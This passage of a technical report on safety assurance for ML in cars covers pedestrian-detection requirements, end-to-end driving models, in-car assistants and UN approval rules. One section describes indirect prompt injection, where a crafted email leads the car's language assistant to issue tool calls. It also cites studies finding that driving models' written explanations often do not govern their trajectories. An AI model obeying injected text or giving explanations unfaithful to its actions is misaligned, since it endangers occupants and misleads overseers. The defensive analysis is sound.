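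The requirements for stop signs start from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which engineers set at vehicle level. Hawkins derives three from the analysis:

- The network shall correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
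- The AI system shall place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The wording on false detections could mean that at least 99% of the frames without a sign must be free of false detections, or that the network must never report a nonexistent sign with a confidence above 99%. A developer and a reviewer could read it differently and both believe that the network had passed.

Position is also ambiguous, because a camera measures it much more accurately across the road than along it. SMIRK's camera has 752 pixels across a 45-degree field of view, so a person 1.75 metres tall appears about 20 pixels high at 80 metres. If the network draws the box one pixel too short, and the software estimates distance from the height of the box, the person seems about 4 metres farther away. No network using that camera alone could reliably place the person to within 1.2 metres along the road, let alone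 the 50 centimetres that Borg and colleagues require in SMIRK. The interface description should therefore state the tolerance in each direction and which sensor supplies the distance.

Developers also measure a network's performance with scores rather than in metres. Hawkins combines the three requirements into one score, *mean average precision*, which reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The network must score at least 0.90, and the developers must show that meeting this threshold also satisfies the three original requirements.

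In tests with artificial haze, the selected network kept its score up to a haze level of 0.5. Developers should report limits like this to the engineers of the surrounding system. But this one is of little use to them as it stands, because a car cannot measure haze on an image-editing scale. Someone has to convert 0.5 into visibility in metres or a quantity that the car's sensors can measure.

### Three detections in five frames

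The stop-sign requirement leaves out how the missed frames are distributed. Suppose the example car brakes only if the network detects the pedestrian in at least three of five consecutive frames, and the network misses 5% of frames. Braking then fails if it misses three, four or all five. If the misses are independent, the probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

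But frames taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so if the network misses a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. Every network in this table misses 5% of frames on average.

| How the misses occur | Pedestrians for whom braking fails |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 0.12% |
| One pedestrian in ten is hard to detect (41% of frames missed), the rest are easy (1% missed) | 3.3% |
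| All five frames missed together, or none | 5% |
| Always exactly three frames in a group of five | 8.3% |

The last row is the mathematical worst case and is unlikely in practice. The second row is quite plausible and nearly 30 times worse than the first. If a car passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it would overlook about one sign in 8,600 miles if the misses are independent, and five in every 1,000 if they coincide perfectly.

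A description that gives only "95% of frames" is therefore not enough for the engineers of the braking function to calculate how often it will fail. They also need either a description of how misses depend on one another or a requirement on whole sequences. Borg and colleagues required that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, SMIRK's network miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. If the network meets this requirement, the three-in-five rule fails in at most 1% of sequences, however the misses cluster. The requirement is demanding, and even the network with independent misses would violate it, because it misses the pedestrian in two or more images in 2.3% of sequences. Testers must also keep the images in order, because a test on shuffled single images measures only the average miss rate.

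### SMIRK's monitor for unfamiliar images

SMIRK's second trained model monitors for unfamiliar images. It is an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image, here into 1,024 numbers, and then to rebuild the image from them. It rebuilds images fairly accurately if they resemble its training images, and badly otherwise. SMIRK rejects an image if the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version exceeds 0.004.

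*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes such monitors as a way to check, during operation, the assumptions that developers embedded in the training data. This is useful because the developers may never have written those assumptions down. The check is limited, though, because an image that resembles the training data can still lead to a wrong detection, which the monitor will let through.

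Borg and colleagues found the monitor highly unreliable for objects close to the car and switched it off at distances under 10 metres. SMIRK examines objects only in the last four seconds before a collision, and a car moving at less than 9 km/h covers under 10 metres in that time. At those speeds, the monitor therefore never runs for a stationary object.

Once SMIRK's monitor rejects an object, the object stays rejected whatever later images show. If the monitor wrongly rejects the first image in which the network detects a real pedestrian, SMIRK will not brake for that person, even though dozens more images follow. Borg and colleagues could adopt this policy because SMIRK's input space has only one object at a time. On a city street, the car would have to keep track of which object it had rejected.

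### What the SMIRK safety case covers

Borg and colleagues generated all the images in the simulator. The training and test data came from 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The team used different figures for training, for the developers' own tests and for the final verification. Engineers from a company that was not involved in developing the model led the final verification. The simulated car stood still in all these scenarios, although SMIRK has to work in a moving car.

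For the tests of the complete system, 38 scenarios were selected from 2,754 possible combinations of conditions such as distance, walking direction and car speed. The aim was to cover every pair of conditions at least once. Variants with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values were also planned.

The SMIRK study concludes that the evidence is sufficient for the ML component under the system's narrow operating conditions, but that even such a simple case needs extensive documentation. One lesson is that the simulator limits how well the examples represent reality, especially the negative ones. For example, a test in which the monitor rejects a plain cone does not show that it will reject a statue or a poster of a person.

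Test results for object detection are easy to misread. Borg and colleagues score a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover, and they count a score below 0.5 as a false positive. In two of their examples, the network found a real pedestrian but drew the box badly, with scores of 0.3 and 0.4. Braking would have been right in both cases if the pedestrian was on a collision course. A false positive in a test report on the network therefore does not mean ghost braking, and an engineer who copies the false positive rate into a calculation for the whole car will get the wrong answer.

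The safety case omits much of what an integration review would need. It does not cover security and assumes no particular vehicle architecture. Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK to share sensors and brakes with other driver assistance systems but do not examine how these would interact. The brakes are simulated. SMIRK is also designed only for upright pedestrians, so a person lying on the road, like the woman in San Francisco after the first collision, is outside its input space.

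### From the development computer to the car

Developers normally train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller chip in the car. The conversion often makes the network's numbers less precise to save memory and time. SMIRK accepts a detection as a pedestrian if its confidence is at least 0.448, a threshold that Borg and colleagues chose to keep false positives low on their development data. After a conversion, a pedestrian who scored 0.452 might score 0.444, and SMIRK would miss them. SMIRK must also process ten images a second, but this requirement applies to the simulation, and a car's chip might be slower.

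ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires developers to identify the differences between the two environments and assess their effect on safety. They must then integrate the components step by step, verify at each step that the result matches the architecture and meets its requirements, and validate the AI system inside the surrounding system. Hawkins's worked example stops at verification of the trained network, so it does not illustrate these steps.

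For their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners and then held six more interviews to evaluate their own proposals. They report that the boundary between software and hardware is particularly difficult, because a manufacturer sells many variants of a car and has to test the combinations. Some individuals knew ISO/PAS 8800, but companies mostly had no formal process for following it. The sample is small and most of the first group worked in Sweden, but a reviewer in 2026 should not assume that a supplier has the documents ISO/PAS 8800 calls for.

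### Who breaks down the risk?

Before any of this can start, somebody has to turn an acceptable risk for the whole car into a figure for the network. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming this has already happened. They describe the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away. In their view, ISO 26262 is poorly suited to components that will always fail occasionally, and ISO 21448 recommends breaking down the risk but is vague about how to do it.

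Werling and colleagues' own method combines measurements of the parts with simulations of the whole. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. Allowing for the limited data, they estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same claim.

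As with ASIL decomposition, the saving depends on independence, which the first analysis assumes. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 a condition such as heavy spray blinds two sensors at once. The car then fails at least ten times in 100,000 encounters, roughly nine times the estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters would have about a 10% chance of including such a case. The framework has a separate step for dependent performance, and a reviewer should ask to see its results.

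ISO in effect accepts this description of ISO/PAS 8800 but regards it as a division of labour, with risk analysis left to the vehicle's engineers. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, give a more practical answer in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Their example is a network that decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the wheel. They derive nine measurable requirements from one general requirement and propose to test the network against a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, tightening the requirements and testing again if it misses.

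The numbers in Abbaspour and colleagues' example show how difficult the breakdown is. One requirement demands at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the network classifies the road five times a second, the minimum rate they set for its confidence score, it does so 180,000 times in ten hours. The 99% figure would then permit 1,800 errors, while the hourly limit permits one. The two could be reconciled if "false classification" meant an error that lasts for some time, but the requirement does not state this. They offer the example only as a proof of concept, but it supports the complaint from BMW's side that the breakdown is the hard part and that ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply it.

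Werling and colleagues limit their criticism to Level 3 and above, because at lower levels an attentive driver can make up for many failures. In emergency braking, the driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. The engineers of the example car therefore need a breakdown at least for ghost braking, and the architecture description should refer to the document that contains it.

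### Fields for I1, I2 and I3

The entries below are invented. They come on top of the units, timing and checks that any interface description contains.

| Interface | Added field | Entry for the example car |
|---|---|---|
| I1, images | Format the network expects | Resolution, red-green-blue order, ten images a second |
| I1 | Camera | Model, lens and mounting height; any change requires new tests |
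| I1 | Input space | Dry or wet roads, day or street lighting, upright pedestrians within 80 m |
| I1 | Rejected images | Pre-processing reports "no valid image", never an empty list |
| I2, radar | Alignment with the images | Radar reading and image no more than 20 ms apart |
| I2 | Shared weaknesses | Results from encounters in which radar and camera both failed, with the conditions |
| I3, braking requests | Basis of a request | Pedestrian detected in three of five images, with a radar object at the same place |
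| I3 | Failure rate | At most 1% of five-image sequences, measured on images in their original order |
| I3 | Known insufficiencies | People lying on the road; visibility below a stated distance |
| I3 | Network version and threshold | Version number, confidence threshold, and the chip used for the tests |
| I3 | Reason for no request | "Road clear" and "cannot tell" are separate values |

The alignment entry for I2 follows from the car's speed. At 70 km/h the car travels 1.9 metres in a tenth of a second, so if the image is a tenth of a second older than the radar reading, the fusion program can match a pedestrian with the wrong object. The link between the detector and the fusion program needs its own record of what a box and a confidence value mean. A model that turns images directly into driving commands has no such link.

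Some entries are no longer valid after an update. Ullrich and colleagues point out that further training changes a network's internal values and makes earlier validation obsolete. The image format and camera can stay the same after such an update, but the supplier has to measure the failure rate, shared weaknesses and known insufficiencies again, and choose the threshold again. A reviewer who sees a new version number beside old figures should ask for the test report.

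## End-to-end driving models and in-car language assistants, from 2023: what is left to describe

An engineer can check the detector's output at its link to the fusion program, before that program acts on it. Since about 2023, several developers have built driving systems without such a link. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional chain for automated driving. Perception detects and tracks objects, localization works out where the car is, prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. In an *end-to-end* model, one neural network replaces most of this chain. It receives sensor data and outputs either steering commands or a *trajectory*, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds.

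### What the missing link carried

Suppose the maker of the example car replaces the detection, fusion and decision programs with one network that outputs a trajectory. The cables I1, I2 and I3 stay. But the limit on missed pedestrians in five-image sequences and the three-in-five rule no longer apply, because the network reports no pedestrians. The same would be true of SMIRK's rule against flying pedestrians. Checks at the input and output ends still work, because a monitor for unfamiliar images needs only the input, and the radar monitor needs only the braking request and the radar data.

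Engineers can no longer show the network 5,000 recorded images and count the pedestrians it misses. They have to run it in a car or a simulator and see whether the car brakes. If it doesn't, they cannot tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or wrongly predicted that she would wait. Accident investigators lose the same information. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded how it classified the woman at each moment.

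The trajectory is a new interface, and its description needs the time step, the tolerance, the part of the car whose position the points describe, and the rule that converts the points into braking. At 70 km/h a car covers 9.7 metres in half a second, or 8.8 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s². If the points are half a second apart, the first point differs by only 0.9 metres between cruising and emergency braking. An error of 10 centimetres in that point changes the implied braking by 0.8 m/s².

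There is a good case for no longer linking perception to planning through labelled boxes. A box labelled "pedestrian" omits that the person is looking at her phone or has one foot off the kerb. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever her label changed, and a network without labels cannot make that mistake. Developers can also train an end-to-end model directly on how well the car drives, which a detector's score measures poorly, as SMIRK's badly drawn boxes around real pedestrians showed.

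### How the developers describe their systems

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and reports that Tesla relies on cameras alone. Because this is a journalist's summary, a reviewer would need the companies' own documents to know whether their networks also produce outputs that can be inspected.

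Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, warns in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that pure end-to-end networks risk failures that are hard to explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that the company had tried such systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar. Neither the post nor the interview gives figures from those trials, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo proposes favour its own head start.

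Waymo's main driving model combines end-to-end training with outputs that engineers can read. It replaced an early collection of small specialised models that Waymo found unmaintainable. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the model fuses camera, lidar and radar data. Another, a language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane itself is clear. Both parts pass *embeddings*, long lists of numbers whose meaning the network has learned and no engineer has defined, to a decoder that generates the trajectory. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road, which Waymo uses to check the car's behaviour as it drives. Engineers can attach requirements to these readable outputs without limiting the decoder to the information they contain.

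A separate layer in the car checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer independent, but in its 2025 post, the decoder that generates the trajectory also generates signals for validating it. If the layer relies on the model's list of objects and the model misses a pedestrian, the layer will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. The 2026 post describes the layer as AI-based, so the usual argument for a checker, that it is simple enough to verify, needs new evidence. Neither post gives the layer's failure rate. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reads the 2025 post as an attempt to build trust after Waymo's cars were involved in deadly incidents with pets. Such a post can show a reviewer what to ask for, but it is weak evidence that the controls work.

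Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance chips and software, keeps more of the old links between modules. In Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025), sensing, planning and acting have separate models, and the core safety principles are a fixed set of untrained rules called RSS. Mobileye also uses a language model to interpret complex scenes. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), this model sends structured guidance to the planner, outputs no trajectory and stays outside the safety layer. If Mobileye can list every form this guidance may take, a tester can try them all, including incorrect guidance. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) also argues for a middle path between separate modules and a single network.

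Mobileye has also published a rule for combining three systems, for example to locate a lane. A *primary* system gives an answer, a *guardian* judges whether it is valid, and a *fallback* supplies another answer if the guardian rejects the first. If each fails with probability ε, and independently, the combination is wrong only when at least two of them fail, with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε².

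If each system fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million. As with ASIL decomposition, a rare shared cause of failure can undo much of this gain, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that the systems fail independently before accepting the formula.

Nvidia, which sells computers and driving software to car makers, offers Alpamayo, a *vision-language-action model*. It receives camera images, writes a sentence explaining what the car should do, and generates a trajectory. eWeek's *Nvidia Built a Self-Driving Car That Can Explain Why It's Braking* reports that the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs Alpamayo in parallel with a conventional backup system. The backup still has its internal links, so engineers can specify and test it as before. It protects the car only if it takes over in time, so the description needs to include the rule for switching, the delay, and which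 system's command the car follows when the two disagree.

Werling and colleagues describe such a rule more precisely for BMW's Level 3 system. A comfort channel plans the driving from all the sensors together. Separately, the system computes safety constraints from each individual sensor channel, and if the car violates two or more of them, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory. A tester can check the inputs, the threshold and the response. Because of the threshold, a hazard that only one sensor detects does not trigger the switch.

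Published measurements of such layers are rare. *SafetyNet* (2021), an early example, compares a learned planner with and without a fallback layer in simulation. The layer cut collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. These results show that a fallback can help a great deal, but they come from one planner in one simulator, so another manufacturer could not reuse the figures.

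### Does the trajectory depend on the explanation?

Alpamayo's sentence and Waymo's list of objects are both intermediate outputs that people can read. They are evidence about the car's behaviour only if the trajectory depends on them. Sometimes the architecture description alone is enough to rule out that dependence. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which one set of visual features produces both the text and the trajectory, and the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text. If the description does show a connection, engineers still have to test whether it affects the trajectory.

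In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much the text that four driving models write affects the trajectories they generate. They kept the images fixed, deleted the text or rewrote the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model generate a new trajectory. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because any change of wording can shift the trajectory a little. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

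The table gives their results for three models on 349 recorded driving events. Each percentage is the average trajectory change as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. The last column covers only scenes in which the model's original text stated a move to the left or right.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Trajectory ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
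| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually agrees with its trajectory, but rewriting the decision in the text moves the trajectory much less than deleting the text. The two probably agree because both depend on the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives. Someone who only compared its explanations with its driving might therefore wrongly conclude that the explanation controls the car. In Alpamayo-1.5, the content of the text has a larger effect on the trajectory, but the stated side matches the trajectory no more often than chance.

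That last result probably understates the agreement. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the trajectory ended on, but the model's statements include small moves, such as nudging past a stopped truck. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left and still end up on the right. Even so, the median endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by only 1 centimetre.

The researchers also edited the images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the new trajectory did not always carry out the manoeuvre that the text described.

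In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), Chembu, Rao and colleagues asked 13 models which objects in a scene were affecting the car and what would change if, say, a green light were red. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, against 45.8% for guessing, and four did worse than guessing. Across the models, the correlation between these scores and trajectory error was only −0.1, so good answers do not predict good driving from one model to the next. This correlation does not show whether a particular model's trajectory depends on its text. They tested that directly on only one scene, where contradictory explanations left Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory unchanged. The modest effect found across 349 events deserves more weight.

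In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. Human evaluators of a driving model found no consistent link between better reasoning and better trajectories. Further training raised the paper's measure of faithfulness by 4% over the leading alignment method and by 18% over training on trajectory error alone. A measurement of how a model's reasoning relates to its driving therefore no longer applies after the model is updated, and the same is true of a measured miss rate.

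A car could also compare the text with the trajectory while driving. This is hard, according to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), because the text refers to the scene, as in "yield to the cyclist", while the trajectory is a list of positions. A checker has to locate the cyclist before it can determine whether the car is yielding, so it needs its own object detector, a component that the end-to-end design had removed.

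Both sets of tests covered models that researchers could run themselves, so they don't show whether Waymo's list of objects affects the trajectory. Waymo could run the equivalent test by deleting a pedestrian from the list and recording whether the trajectory changes and whether the validation layer still flags it. For every readable output, the interface description should state whether it is used to generate the trajectory, which checks use it, and the result of such a test.

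### Which claims move to the whole vehicle

| Design | What engineers can still specify and test separately | What then rests on tests of the whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| One network from sensors to trajectory | Sensors, image format, input space, trajectory format, network version, limits in the brake controller | That the car notices pedestrians, predicts their movement and brakes for them |
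| Readable outputs and a validation layer (Waymo) | The above, plus accuracy of the listed objects and the layer's rules | That the car drives safely around anything missing from the list |
| Separate models and fixed rules (Mobileye) | The above, plus the links between sensing, planning and acting | That the parts work together and the rules suit real traffic |
| Network beside a conventional system (Nvidia in the CLA) | Every link in the conventional system, and the switching rule | How the car drives while the network is in control, and whether the switch comes in time |

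Of these developers, Waymo has published by far the most evidence of this kind. It reports more than 270 million autonomous miles through June 2026. In the slides *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026) claims between 82% and 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver in three categories of severity. These are the company's own figures, and they cover the complete service, so they cannot show how much the validation layer contributed.

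The miles also span many software versions. If a new version drives *n* miles without a serious failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10 million miles therefore takes about 30 million failure-free miles. Waymo's reported total grew from roughly 170 million to 270 million in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week, so each version would need about eight weeks. A manufacturer without a driverless fleet cannot collect those miles before every update. It could count miles that customers drive with driver assistance, but the human driver may have prevented failures. Waymo calls the step from driver assistance to full autonomy a "false summit" for a similar reason (Electrek, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*).

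Simulation fills part of the gap. Waymo (2026) describes a model that generates artificial camera and lidar data to test the whole driving system on events too rare to wait for on real roads. But the driver, the simulator and the program that scores the driving all derive from the same foundation model. If that model poorly represents people lying on the road, the simulator may rarely produce a realistic one, and the scoring program may not detect when the car handles it badly. A reviewer should ask for some scenarios and some scoring that don't derive from that model.

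Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that failing no more often than human drivers is necessary but not sufficient, partly because human statistics include drunk and careless driving. They would also require the developer to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Mobileye has an interest in this argument, because its design uses explicit rules that make such a line easier to write down. The argument is still sound, because a car with a good average record can endanger a small group of people far more than others.

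### Assistants that can operate the car

In the example car, the infotainment unit sends the driver's settings over I7. Suppose the manufacturer adds a *language model*, a neural network that is trained on text and can answer ordinary speech, and allows it to make *tool calls*, requests that vehicle software carries out. The driver says she is cold, and the model calls the heating function with the value 22 degrees. The setting on I7 now depends on how the model interprets all the text it has received, only some of which came from the driver.

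| Crossing | Who can influence it | Authority it should carry |
|---|---|---|
| Speech in the cabin | Driver, passengers, a voice on the radio | A request, limited by who is speaking |
| Messages and emails that the assistant reads aloud | Anyone who can write to the driver | None; the text is only something to read |
| Web pages and other retrieved documents | Their authors | None |
| Tool calls to the car | The model, and through it everyone above | Only what the manufacturer has granted for that function |
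| Replies from a cloud-hosted model | The hosting company, and anyone who compromises it | The same as a call from a model in the car |

A language model receives the driver's request and a stranger's email as text, and nothing reliably prevents it from treating the email as an instruction. Exploiting this weakness is called *indirect prompt injection*. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a crafted email expose sensitive data without a click from the user. Microsoft has since patched it. In the example car, the infotainment unit would send a call that originated in an email as a normal setting. The call would pass the range check on I4, and any authentication tag would be valid because the genuine infotainment unit sent it. The trust boundary record for I7 therefore has to state that a valid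 message no longer shows that the driver asked for the change.

Qi and colleagues recommend controls outside the model, such as minimal permissions for each tool, checks on tool calls before they take effect, human approval, and tamper-evident logs. The entries below apply these controls to the example car.

| Call | Control outside the model |
|---|---|
| Change the music or temperature | Fixed limits on the value |
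| Open a window or the boot | The unit that moves it checks the car's speed and refuses if the car is moving too fast |
| Unlock the doors | The driver confirms with a button that the model cannot operate |
| Switch off emergency braking | The assistant has no such function |

*From Intent to Action* (2026) tests whether language models can make these decisions. Each scenario combines a command with the speaker's role, the authorization status, the state of the vehicle and the available tools, and the model must choose one of seven decisions. The scenario inputs are the right fields for an interface description. But the car already has data on its speed and available functions, so an ordinary program can apply the strict rules. The model then only has to interpret the request, and the rules limit what a wrong interpretation can do.

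There are still few tests of assistants built for cars. For *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), BMW supplied an assistant that answers questions from the vehicle manual, and competing programs searched for questions where it left out safety information that the driver needed. The best program, from Exida, reached a failure rate of 57%. Drivers would see fewer failures because they would not be searching for them. But failures were easy to find, and a driver may act on an incomplete answer about, for example, how to fit a child seat. The competition tested only the assistant's answers, so it is not evidence of what an assistant might do with the windows or doors. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in voice assistants, concludes that researchers have not sufficiently evaluated attacks that begin with speech and end in a consequential action.

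When the model runs in the cloud, the interface description needs more entries. The hosting company can replace the model without any change to the software in the car, so the register of that software may not show the replacement. The manufacturer should record the exact model version, require notice before a replacement, and repeat its tests on the new one. The description should also state which recordings and messages leave the car, and what happens to unfinished requests when the connection drops. If a reply is delayed, a driver may ask for the boot to open while the car is parked, and the car may be moving when the command arrives, so the unit that controls the boot has to check the speed again at that moment.

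## Approval authorities, to 2026: from a documentation package to a safety case

Manufacturers and their suppliers exchange most of the records covered so far and decide how detailed to make them. Where the law requires type approval, as in the EU and Japan, the manufacturer must also give an authority some of this information before selling the car. The UN regulations on steering and driver assistance require a fuller description than Regulation No. 155 does, in an annex that regulators have revised as cars have taken over more of the driving.

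### One annex in three regulations

According to the introduction to the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), steering used to depend on a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, and regulators regarded a sufficiently strong link as not liable to fail. They later decided to allow steering without one. An inspector can measure a steel column, but needs a description to judge the electronics that replace it.

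The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at up to 130 km/h, without further input from the driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 171* (2024) covers systems that help with both steering and speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. Each has its own version of the annex.

| | No. 79, Annex 6 | No. 157, Annex 4 | No. 171, Annex 3 |
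|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | List with working ranges | Also how each input affects the system's behaviour | As in No. 157 |
| Layout drawing | Units and connections | Also object detection, decision-making, data storage and any remote supervision | Units and connections |
| Sensor mounting | No entry | Position, surrounding materials, tolerance on angle | No entry in the layout clauses |
| Safety analysis | Faults, and interactions with other vehicle systems | Also misreading of the surroundings, misuse by the driver, and cyberattacks | As in No. 157 |
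| Audit of safety management | No | Yes | Yes |

The entry on sensor mounting is easy to overlook. If a repair leaves the example car's camera turned 1 degree to one side, a pedestrian 80 metres ahead appears 1.4 metres from her true position. That is enough to make her appear to be in the car's path when she is on the kerb, or the reverse. Systems approved under Regulation No. 171 can depend on cameras just as much, so a reviewer of a file under that regulation should ask for the mounting tolerance separately.

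### Three entries for the braking system

Regulation No. 171 covers only continuous assistance, and emergency braking has its own regulation, No. 152. The example car can still illustrate Annex 3, whose items would apply to almost any electronic control system.

The manufacturer lists every input with its working range. For every output, it gives the system's range of control and states whether the system controls the output directly or through another vehicle system. It lists the units, meaning the smallest parts that engineers would identify or replace as one piece, and outlines what each does. It draws the connections and shows which signals each one carries. Where signals share a cable, it gives their priorities if these could affect safety. It explains what the system does when something fails.

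| Required entry | Entry for the example car |
|---|---|
| An input, its range and its effect | Distance to the object ahead, from the radar over I2; 1 to 150 m; the driving computer requests braking only if the radar reports an object where the camera network detects a pedestrian |
| An output, its range and the kind of control | Deceleration; 0 to 8 m/s²; indirect, because the driving computer sends a request over I3 and the brake controller sets the pressure |
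| Behaviour under a fault | After three missed heartbeats on I3, the brake controller ends emergency braking, releases the brakes if the car is moving, holds them if it is standing still, and warns the driver |

The word "indirect" in the output entry matters because, under Annex 3, a function that a higher-level system can override becomes part of the system that the manufacturer has to describe. The driving computer can apply the brakes when the driver has not, so the manufacturer must include the brake controller in the file even if another company built it.

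The input entry works well for a distance but badly for an image. A colour image of the size SMIRK uses contains about 1.1 million numbers (752 × 480 × 3), and nobody can explain how each one affects the braking. A manufacturer would reasonably enter "camera image" as one input, with pixel values from 0 to 255, but an image with its red and blue values swapped is also within that range.

The fault entry lacks a deadline, and the clauses on connections and signals do not require a limit on delay. The car with the hidden queue on I3 would satisfy the entry above, although its brakes release after 220 ms instead of the intended 100 ms. The list of units gives a reviewer another chance to find the queue, because the list should include a zone controller that carries I3.

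Annex 3 also requires the manufacturer to give a single hardware marking to blocks in the diagram that are programs on the same computer. In the example car, the detection, fusion and decision programs and the monitor would all carry the driving computer's marking. A reviewer who had read that the monitor was independent of the other programs would see from the markings that they share a processor.

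By using these markings, the manufacturer affirms that the equipment it supplies matches the document. It must change a unit's identification when new software alters the unit's function "as far as this Regulation is concerned". The manufacturer is the first to judge whether retraining a neural network has that effect.

### Confidential analysis and the authority's tests

The file has two parts. The manufacturer submits the formal package, which contains the description, with its application. It keeps the analysis of how the system behaves under each hazard or fault, which may contain trade secrets, but must open it to inspectors, for example at its engineering offices. Both parts must stay available for ten years after production ends. (Regulation No. 157 adds a brief information document, which becomes part of the approval itself.)

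This arrangement protects the companies' designs, but it leaves the authority with a description of the controls and little of the reasoning behind them. The authority's report must list the versions of the documents its inspectors examined, so someone investigating a crash six years later can identify the right analysis but has to go to the manufacturer to read it.

The wording of each requirement affects what counts as evidence. If the system "shall" do something, it must always do it, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances that prevent the system from doing so. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that UNECE accepts testing cannot fully verify, so the authority has to assess the design. The description is a large part of the evidence for these requirements, and an error in it can carry over into the approval. If a manufacturer fails to meet a requirement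 in either of the two weaker forms, it has to show why, and how the system still avoids unreasonable risk.

The authority then tests a selection of the declared functions, following the manufacturer's procedures unless the regulation has its own. It also simulates an internal fault in at least one unit and compares the reaction with the manufacturer's analysis. It must not test several units failing at once, so an inspector cannot test directly whether two elements are independent and must rely on the analysis the manufacturer keeps. The inspector may still simulate a fault in a part that both elements share. In the example car, simulating a false obstacle report from the radar could show that the monitor and the main chain fail together.

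One faulty unit is a small sample, but the model form for the authority's report has fields for the units tested and the faults simulated, so a later reader can at least see the size of the sample.

In November 2026, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved a Mercedes-Benz system under Regulation No. 171. CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* (2026) reported the company's statement that this was the first German approval for assisted driving over a whole journey. According to dpa-AFX's *Mercedes-Benz Wins German Approval For Point-To-Point Driving Assistance* (2026), owners of eligible cars will be able to add the functions over the air. Annex 3 partly covers such additions. If a car leaves the factory with the hardware and software for a safety-related function, the manufacturer has to declare the function even if it is switched off, and the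 annex applies before anyone can use it.

### Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

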